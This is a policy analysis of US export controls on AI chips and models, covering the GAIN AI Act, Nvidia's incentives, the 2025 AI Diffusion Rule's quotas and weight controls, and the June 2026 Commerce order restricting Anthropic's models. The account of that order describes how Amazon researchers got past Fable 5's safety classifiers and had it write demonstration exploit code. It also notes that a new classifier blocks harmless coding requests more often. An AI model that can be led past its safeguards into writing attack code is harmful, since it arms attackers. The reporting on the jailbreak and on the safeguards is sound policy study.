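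BIS could use similar conditions against an allied project, but it would first have to require a licence for the destination or the use. It could then offer to approve chips for France as long as American customers did not have to wait longer, which sounds much milder than a ban. The 50 per cent limit would matter little, because a project that took 10 per cent of Nvidia's output would reach it only if American customers took less than 20 per cent. But the condition on delays could block the whole order, depending on what BIS accepted as a normal wait.

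The rule also suggests how BIS could justify controls that respond to a shortage, even though ECRA's policy statement does not list short supply as a ground for export controls. BIS presented the rule's supply conditions as a matter of national security, saying they would help ensure that China's computing capability did not exceed that of the United States. It could make a similar but less convincing argument about France.

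### The GAIN AI Act

Congress came close to enacting the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks introduced in 2025 and which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers first. The earliest version put American orders ahead of all foreign ones, including those from allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option*. That version would have mattered most to a coalition. If American companies wanted every chip Nvidia could make and had the right to buy each one first, the coalition would get none, even if no official refused it.

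On 9 October 2025 the Senate passed the annual defence bill, which included the act, by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). Accounts of that text differ on whom it would have affected. In *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supported the act, described the draft as giving Americans priority over sales abroad. In *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, he described the version that passed as giving them priority over "countries of concern", a group that includes China but not France. Baker Botts' *“America First” for AI Chips* says that a chipmaker applying for an export licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American orders. On either reading of the passed text, the act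 would not have covered chips for France, because they need no licence.

CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the act would also cover older chips that Nvidia had designed for foreign markets and that American customers presumably did not want. The White House opposed the act too. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration feared that the act would interfere with a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology. If the government wants other countries to depend on American chips, it loses something by refusing a foreign buyer even when Nvidia loses no sales, and the formula leaves out that loss.

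By December 2025 the act had lost support, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025), and Congress left it out of the final defence bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) says the January rule adopted the act's core principles. Banks's next bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports of less advanced AI chips would not undermine American supply or divert foundry capacity. It would also ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

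Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put this bill into the final defence package. Both chambers still had to pass the package. The bill would not restrict sales to allies, but it would write a test of American supply into law for some chip exports, and Congress could later apply that test to more countries.

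### Chips made for one market

A shortage lowers the cost of refusing a buyer only if other customers want the same chip. When the licence requirement of April 2025 stopped H20 sales to China, Nvidia was left with H20s that were hard to sell elsewhere because American companies could buy much faster chips. It took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter for H20 stock and for components it had promised to buy, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders. A few months later it sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but there were far too few buyers for the rest.

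If the US refused to license an allied project's order of standard Blackwells, Nvidia could sell them to a data centre in Texas instead. The coalition might therefore do better to order something American customers would not want, such as servers built to European security requirements, so that Nvidia would lose more from a refusal. Nvidia would probably also ask for a large deposit, because it lost money on H20 chips when the US restricted their sale to China.

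### Why Nvidia wants more buyers than it can serve

Leicht expects Nvidia to argue for the coalition because it wants a wide range of customers. A seller with only a few large customers has to worry that they will force its prices down by acting together or delaying purchases. In the October quarter, the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, bought 56 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre products, worth $60.1 billion. Several also design their own AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Kress largely avoided the question when an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to compete with those chips.

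A coalition of governments with no good chip of its own would be a useful counterweight to the hyperscalers. On the figures above, losing the coalition as a customer would cost Nvidia $32 billion a year in gross profit if there were no shortage. Nvidia would lose the same amount if its gross margin on all data-centre sales fell by about 7.5 percentage points. During a shortage, refusing the coalition costs no immediate sales, but it could still be expensive if it helped the hyperscalers bargain prices down later.

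The coalition would also be a safer customer than some of those waiting. Kress wrote in November that many AI laboratories and "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit could support. Nvidia has helped to fill the gap with guarantees that could cost it as much as $118 billion, of which $105 billion supports one campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. A sale to a company whose debts Nvidia has guaranteed adds as much to this year's revenue as a sale of the same size to the French treasury, but it leaves Nvidia with more of the risk.

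Nvidia's lobbying fits this view. The company said in November 2025 that cloud companies had sold out of its chips. If that was true, the GAIN AI Act would have cost it few sales, yet it led the campaign against the bill at the time. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million lobbying against it. A year later, with the company under investigation over sales to China, chief executive Jensen Huang told senators that the best chips should go to American companies. Eastland reports that Banks asked Huang why he had opposed a bill to do that, and Huang said he did not know its details. Nvidia's support for a foreign buyer may therefore depend as much on its political position as on demand for its chips.

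### If the shortage ends

Shortages encourage suppliers to expand, and Nvidia's commitments would make a later glut more expensive for the company. It has promised to spend $203 billion on components and capacity in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, and another $92 billion in the year after. If customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still owe much of that money. It would lose more than its margin on each unsold chip, because it would already have paid for the memory. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in 2022, when demand for graphics cards fell and Nvidia took more than $1 billion in charges for stock and supplies it no longer needed.

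Demand for Nvidia's chips could fall if lenders lost confidence in the neoclouds, which Nvidia is now supporting. The neoclouds would stop ordering, and some might sell or rent out their existing chips at low prices. The coalition's guaranteed orders would then be worth far more to Nvidia than they are today.

A project that started in 2027 might not alarm the US government until 2029, when it would still have about half of its chips to buy. On the 60 per cent assumption, those chips would be worth $82 billion to $90 billion. Nvidia could sell them to someone else if chips were still short then. Otherwise, it would lose $62 billion to $67 billion in gross profit at its present margin, and would have a strong reason to ask the President to allow the sale.

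## The 2025 rule that set chip quotas for friendly countries

The United States has once written detailed limits on how much AI computing power friendly countries could have, in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS issued the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration dropped it two days before that deadline, so no buyer was ever held to the quotas. The rule is still the best guide to how US officials might restrict an ally, because its drafters had to decide which allies to trust and how many chips to allow.

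### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send 3A090.a chips, or computers containing them, anywhere in the world. It exempted most buyers in countries the bureau trusted.

| Group | Members | Treatment of chip orders |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | No licence needed once the buyer had signed a certification |
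| Middle | All other countries, such as Poland, Portugal, Israel, Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates | Licence needed, with a quota for each country and an exception for small orders |
| Bottom | Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

The top group left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32. Poland, Czechia, Greece, Portugal and the three Baltic states belong to both organisations but were in the middle group.

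BIS gave two tests for the top group. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which firms would use AI to advance interests it shared with the United States. BIS did not explain how each country did on these tests. The second test is loose enough that an official could probably fail a country for backing a rival to American AI companies.

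A buyer could use the exemption only if it, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all in top-group countries. It had to sign a certification promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. Once a buyer's orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send BIS the certification.

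A project based in France, Canada or Australia could therefore have bought 3 million Blackwells under this rule. But its access to chips would have been less secure than it is today, because the licence requirement was already in place and France was exempt only because it was on a list. If BIS had removed France from the list, French buyers would have dropped into the middle group.

### What a middle-group country could buy

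Each middle-group country could receive 790 million TPP of licensed chips between 2025 and the end of 2027. In H100s, that is

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* rounds each country's quota to 50,000 high-end chips. The quota would cover only about 21,900 B200s, because each B200 uses up more of it. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its quota and refuse applications after that. A government could double its quota by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips.

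The quota was the same for every country, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* pointed out. India, with about 1.4 billion people, would have had the same quota as Malta, with about half a million.

One buyer with a whole country's quota of 50,000 H100s could have trained a model using 10^26 operations, the threshold BIS used for the most advanced models. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, this would take 23 days at perfect efficiency, or about two months at a more realistic 40 per cent. BIS said it wanted middle-group countries to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", and it was relying on the frontier to advance past that threshold. The frontier did advance, and the standard frontier cluster in 2026 has 100,000 chips, many of them faster than an H100.

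An exporter could ship a buyer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These orders did not use up the quota, because BIS counted only licensed chips towards it, and most universities and hospitals would have had no trouble getting the chips they needed. A frontier project could not have got many chips by splitting its order, because BIS applied the limit to the ultimate owner of the chips. To collect 3 million B200s this way, the project would have needed about 1,000 unrelated owners, each buying the maximum every year for four years.

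### Approved data-centre companies

Larger orders could go to "validated end users", companies that BIS had vetted in advance. The rule offered universal approval only to companies headquartered in the top group of countries, and national approval to companies headquartered in either the top or the middle group.

A company with universal approval could build data centres anywhere outside the bottom group. It could put no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power outside the top group, the countries BIS trusted most, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. If it owned the equivalent of 1 million H100s, it could place up to 70,000 in the United Arab Emirates. To place more there, it first had to build more at home or elsewhere in the top group.

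National approval covered one country at a time. It allowed chips in addition to the country's own quota, up to an absolute limit that rose each quarter until 2027.

| Period | Limit per company in each country, million TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,583 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 | 118,700 |
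| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 140,700 |

BIS said these limits were about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need, so it was deliberately keeping companies in friendly countries that far behind the leaders.

The rule also restricted what approved companies could do with the chips. Under the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), they needed BIS's permission to train a model above the threshold for weight controls at a site outside the top group, or to rent out chips for such training to a company from outside the group. They also had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, stop depending on Chinese AI chips, and keep windows out of their server rooms.

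### What the quotas would have meant for 3 million chips

Suppose Leicht's project had its headquarters and data centres in Poland. Its 3 million B200s would have a combined TPP of 108 billion.

| Route | B200s available by the end of 2027 | Share of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Poland's whole quota | 21,900 | 0.7% |
| Poland's quota, doubled after government assurances | 43,900 | 1.5% |
| National approval for one company | 140,700 | 4.7% |
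| Doubled quota plus national approval | 184,600 | 6.2% |

The project would have needed the entire ordinary quotas of 137 countries, or national approval in 22 of them. Even then, its chips would have been spread across the world, and the approved sites could not have trained a frontier model without permission from BIS. The rule set quotas only through 2027, and BIS planned to review them every year, so a four-year project could not have known how many chips it would be allowed to have by the end.

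With its headquarters in France, the same project could have filled French sites without any quota, but it would have struggled to share the benefits. With universal approval, it could have put at most 210,000 of its 3 million chips in Poland, and 750,000 in all the middle-group countries together. A Polish laboratory would have needed BIS's agreement to rent the French cluster to train its own frontier model. The coalition would have had to ask a large part of the EU to help pay for a project that could offer it few of the chips, and this might have weakened the coalition quite badly even if BIS had refused it nothing.

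### The first control on model weights

The rule also created a classification number, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A closed model is one whose developer has not published its weights. BIS had not controlled model weights in this way before.

To estimate the number of operations, a developer could use a formula in the technical notes:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

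N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data, measured in tokens (words or parts of words) for a language model. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight to make its guess, and about four more operations per weight to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, would reach 10^26 operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

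BIS anticipated that a developer might train a smaller model on the output of a larger one and count only the smaller model's operations. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the developer had to count the operations used to train it as well.

The rule exempted open weights. BIS knew of no open model trained above the threshold and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Companies could also adapt an open model and keep the result private without coming under the control if they added no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the current threshold if that was higher.

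The threshold could rise. BIS also exempted any closed model that used fewer operations than a developer would need, with the best published methods, to match the best open model. The effective threshold was therefore whichever was larger:

- 10^26 operations
- the operations needed to match the best open model

For example, if a Chinese laboratory released an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed American models below that figure would no longer need a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. A foreign laboratory could therefore loosen the American control by releasing a sufficiently capable open-weight model.

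Companies from the top group could receive controlled weights without a licence, but had to meet security conditions if they stored them elsewhere. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for anyone else. It was stricter about weights than chips because thieves can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, so one leak could be permanent. It did not require licences for releasing weights to regular employees of top-group companies, whatever their nationality. It also added no restrictions on using a model over a network, the kind of access that allied businesses lost in June 2026.

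The most important part for a foreign project was a matching foreign direct product rule, which would have put model weights under US jurisdiction if they were produced abroad on advanced chips subject to that jurisdiction. Because the same rule extended US jurisdiction to advanced chips worldwide, it would have covered nearly any frontier model trained on Nvidia hardware. A French laboratory that built a model with French money and engineers in a French data centre would still have needed an American licence to give the weights to the Polish defence ministry, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

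The weight control also addressed a gap in the chip controls. If a Polish company trains a model on chips it rents in Virginia, no chips leave the country, but sending the finished model to Warsaw exports its weights. Under this rule, BIS could not easily stop the training, but it could make it illegal to send the weights to Poland. It warned American cloud companies that they could be liable for helping with an unlicensed export of this kind.

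### Why BIS wanted global limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that advanced AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Its earlier controls tried to keep even small numbers of chips from China's military. The 2025 rule instead addressed the risk that large clusters in third countries might give China access to frontier models. Chinese companies had already used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips, and BIS said some risk of theft or diversion remained even in an allied country with strong export controls. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see where the chips went. It would also slow the spread of each generation of models, giving developers and governments time to understand the dangers.

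BIS also cited American technological leadership, which ECRA's policy statement treats as a matter of national security. It did so mainly to explain why American companies needed to build data centres abroad. It never said it wanted to protect them from an allied competitor, but the limits for national approval would have had much the same effect on a competitor in the middle group. BIS justified the worldwide chip requirement under "regional stability", an existing category in its regulations, and its general licensing powers under ECRA. No court had to decide whether this legal basis was sufficient.

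### Objections and replies

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia complained that the government had drafted more than 200 pages in secret, and argued that the restrictions would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in opposing the rule. Microsoft's objection is more telling, because the company was well placed to win universal approval and keep building in countries where its local rivals faced quotas. Microsoft asked the new administration to drop the numerical limits on the middle group but keep the security standards.

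The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that often sides with the technology industry, warned that the rule would press countries to choose between the United States and China. Some might choose whichever offered a steady supply. Defenders of the rule, including Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, replied that China had few advanced chips to offer. Huawei's small output in 2025 supports this argument. But it holds only while China is short of chips, and a government planning its data centres for the 2030s might not want to rely on that shortage lasting.

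European objections were more about status and trust. European Commission members Maroš Šefčovič and Henna Virkkunen said in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and they wanted all member states to be able to buy chips without limits. The rule also fitted badly with the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely, because a company could have needed an American licence to move servers from Berlin to Warsaw. Polish ministers protested too. Poland hosts American troops and in 2024 spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, so it is hard to see why it should count as less reliable than Ireland, which is not in NATO.

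Defenders of the rule pointed out that middle-group countries had several ways to get more chips, and that American cloud companies could still build data centers there. That is a fair answer for a Polish bank that just needs computing power, but it mostly confirms the complaint for a government that wants to depend less on American companies.

Some defenders thought the rule was too loose. Anthropic supported it in April 2025 but wanted BIS to lower the limit for small orders, because smugglers could use several shell companies to buy 1,700 H100s at a time.

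### How the rule ended

In May 2025 BIS called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its officials not to enforce it. It also promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rescission took another 18 months, during which the quotas, the worldwide licence requirement and ECCN 4E091 all remained in the Code of Federal Regulations and companies ignored them, relying on a press release.

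In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked Congress's audit agency whether the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If so, the Commerce Department should have sent it to Congress before it took effect, and Congress would have had a chance to cancel it. Commerce replied that it had only begun rescinding the quota rule and had explained how it would use its discretion in the meantime.

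GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on 12 May, concluded that Commerce's decision not to enforce the 2025 rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The decision was final because Commerce had given its staff a definite instruction and had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments. It also applied to every exporter, had future effect, changed government policy and fell under none of the act's exceptions. The planned rescission was not yet a final action, so Congress did not yet have a rescission to review.

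The decision had little practical force because GAO cannot make Commerce enforce anything, and the act generally keeps courts out of such disputes. But it showed that the companies' legal position was weaker than it looked. A later administration could in theory have pursued them for unlicensed shipments made while the rule was still formally in effect, though a court would probably have sympathised with a company that had believed the government.

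GAO's reasoning also suggests that the Congressional Review Act would probably not cover an is-informed letter to Nvidia about one French customer. The act excludes rules of "particular applicability", which GAO describes as those addressed to an identified entity and based on that entity's own circumstances.

The administration worked on a replacement. Press reports in early 2026 described a draft that would have tied large chip orders to government approval or investment. With a fixed quota, a buyer knows how many chips it may buy, even if the number is low. Under the draft, buyers would have had to negotiate, and a coalition that wanted 3 million chips would have had more to negotiate over than almost any other buyer. The administration withdrew the draft in March 2026.

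BIS finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the November 2026 rule on remote access, but it kept the exception for manufacturers and its worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips. A later administration that wanted quotas for France or Poland would have to restore the licence requirement and set new numbers, but BIS already has a draft of most of the text.

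## How the United States cut off foreign access to an AI model in June 2026

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to send some model weights abroad, but it left foreigners free to use American models over a network. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted that use by telling Anthropic that no foreign national could use its two newest models without a licence. Within hours, nobody could use them. The requirement lasted 18 days. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. The episode is therefore the best evidence of how Washington might treat a foreign project that relies on American AI.

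### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that would use it for defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking.

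Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the administration. An official told Axios that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

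At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic now needed a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" wherever that person was. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy of the letter, reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary (reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026).

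Anthropic could not comply only by blocking connections from abroad, because the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick seems to have expected this. Backlist republished a Wall Street Journal reporter's account of a call that day, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick the company would have to withdraw the model. Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the account is accurate, he used a control on foreigners to cause a recall inside the United States, which ECRA gives him no direct power to order.

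### How serious was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, according to Rozenshtein. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

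Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It gave more detail at the end of the month in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

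If those tests are right, attackers could still get from a Chinese model whatever the order denied them. Anthropic ran the tests and had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has not published evidence against the results. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end, according to IAPP. Some of them presumably also had a stake, because they wanted the model back for their own work.

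Some people suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The digital rights group EFF argued that the administration had repeatedly singled out one AI company. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request, which suggests that officials were worried about more than Anthropic.

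### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, under which Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*, which cites Reuters. Anthropic said it was serving American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

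Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the second letter did not restore access to Fable 5. The version with fewer safeguards therefore became available again first. That order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model than if they were worried only about what it could do.

Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to customers worldwide the next day. Reuters saw his letter. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he cited three commitments by Anthropic:

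- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick reserved the right to bring the requirement back if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. "Circumstances" could mean almost anything, so Anthropic could sell its models again but had no assurance that it could continue to do so.

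Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for the government's own tests. Anthropic says the US government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, so such testing may not protect a developer from a recall.

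Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply anyone, but it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international Glasswing partners.

### When using a model counts as an export

Suppose someone in Lyon asks Fable 5 a question. A data centre in the United States runs the model and sends back an answer, but the model's weights stay in the data centre. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on which part of this exchange the law controls.

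Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them would affect almost nobody outside the company.

The answers do go abroad, and some of them might count as controlled technology. The export regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and working attack code might qualify if the regulations cover the tools it helps someone build. But Lutnick's letter did not identify any such items, and it named the models, not their answers. Most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with hacking, so to justify a complete ban on this theory, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

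Lutnick's letter apparently relied on a third theory, that access to the model is itself a "release" of controlled technology. BIS had taken close to the opposite view for years. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated the remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 on the understanding that BIS needed new powers to control remote use.

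Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. If a rival can reproduce a model's abilities from enough answers, selling access looks like gradually handing over the technology.

Harvard Law Review answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. An engineer can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from object code to source code, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed export. The possibility of extracting source code has therefore not been enough to make the transfer a deemed export. This comparison is convincing for a customer who wants help with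 a spreadsheet, but less so for a laboratory that sends millions of questions in order to copy the model. A foreign frontier project would be more like the laboratory.

### The two powers that Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of ECRA lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela.

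The second provision doesn't clearly justify cutting off ordinary foreign users, such as a dentist in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the model's reported hacking abilities give Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

This matters for chips as well. The main legal doubt about a letter telling Nvidia not to supply a French laboratory is that BIS's rules on individual notices concern particular countries and dangers. In June Commerce applied one of those rules worldwide, and the AI company obeyed the same evening. A letter about chips would be easier to defend, because a chip shipment is plainly an export. The June case does not settle the legal question, but it suggests that the doubt would not stop Commerce from sending such a letter.

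Commerce could in theory have used the Biden-era control on model weights, which was still in its regulations. In May 2025, BIS stopped enforcing that control but did not rescind it, although Harvard Law Review says it did. Commerce would have had to revive part of a rule it had publicly disowned, and even then the control would not have covered customers who used a model over a network.

### Anthropic's foreign employees

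The order applied inside Anthropic's own offices because of the deemed-export rule. The rule covers roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as a French researcher working in San Francisco on a temporary visa.

Commerce has a stronger case for employees than for customers. An employee who works directly with the weights receives the technology itself, which is probably a release, according to Harvard Law Review as well. The case is weaker for an employee who only uses Claude as a customer would, such as someone in the finance department.

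BIS recognized this problem in January 2025, when it let companies from the most trusted countries share weights with regular employees of any nationality. Lutnick's first letter had no such exemption, and Anthropic's foreign staff had to wait two weeks for one. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak. He thought that if it lasted, it would make it very hard for American AI companies to attract the foreign talent they depend on.

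### Objections in Congress and in court

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain his decision. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) points out that section 4817 sets out a process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other departments and public notice. The members asked whether he had followed it and, if not, why he thought he could skip it. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including ones anyone can download, had the same abilities.

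Five days later, Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave him. This is one of the few arguments a company can make under ECRA, and it is stronger here than it would be for chips because of what BIS had said for years about remote software.

Legion also raised the exemption for "informational materials", which Congress wrote to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works with other countries. Harvard Law Review describes the exemption as a limit on IEEPA that the export regulations lack, but ECRA contains it too, so Legion can cite it against Commerce. A model that answers in text is more like a publication than a chip is, and American readers had lost access to the model along with foreign ones. But a judge might hesitate to apply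 the exemption to a system that can write attack code.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have claimed another exception, for software already in wide circulation. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But none of them had a copy, so the exception fits poorly.

Commerce dropped the licence requirement a week after Legion sued. A withdrawal like this normally leaves a court with nothing to cancel, so the government could apply its legal theory for 18 days without having to defend it through to a court ruling.

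### How allies reacted

The letter arrived just before the Group of Seven summit in France, which Lutnick attended with the President. Before the summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, according to The State of AI. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to end access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. Losing the models also set back allies' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

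Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate kill switch against Europe or any other ally, whether it was a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one. He is probably right about the motive, because American customers lost Fable 5 for as long as everyone else did, and nothing suggests that anyone in Washington was thinking about French AI policy.

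Allies still have reason to worry, because officials could cut them off without meaning to. Lutnick's letter applied equally to a hospital in Lyon and a Russian intelligence agency, and the first exemptions went to American organisations. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, thought the danger from the models had been overstated, but said that doubts about the United States as a partner and its companies as suppliers were justified. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) was more concerned with how quickly the policy had changed in both directions, which makes it hard to plan.

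### What a foreign frontier project would lose

Leicht's plan includes $3 billion for access to foreign AI agents, mainly to help the project's engineers write code and run experiments. The June cutoff would have done only modest damage to such a project, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and the engineers could have switched to Opus 4.8 that evening. A longer control on only the newest models would leave the engineers with tools about a generation older than those at American laboratories. Since laboratories use these tools to develop the next model, the gap might widen over time.

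If Commerce cut off every American model, the project would have to use an open one such as Kimi K3. The project could run Kimi K3 on its own machines, so Commerce could not cut off access with a letter, but the agents would then use chips that the project wanted for training.

The project would also lose the best models to learn from. Distillation is the obvious use, but developers also routinely compare their models with the leading ones to find weaknesses. They may also use a stronger model to grade answers or to look for holes in their own security, and a project whose work was worth stealing would badly need that security help.

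A coalition that had announced a rival to Claude could lose access to the model without any action by the Commerce Department, unless it negotiated an exception with Anthropic. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models, and in 2025 the company cut off OpenAI for breaking them.

Work with researchers in the United States would become harder too. Under a control like June's, an Anthropic engineer in California would need a licence to show a controlled model's weights to a visiting colleague from Paris. American universities and companies would probably avoid joint projects even where the law did not require it, because few could be sure what counted as a release.

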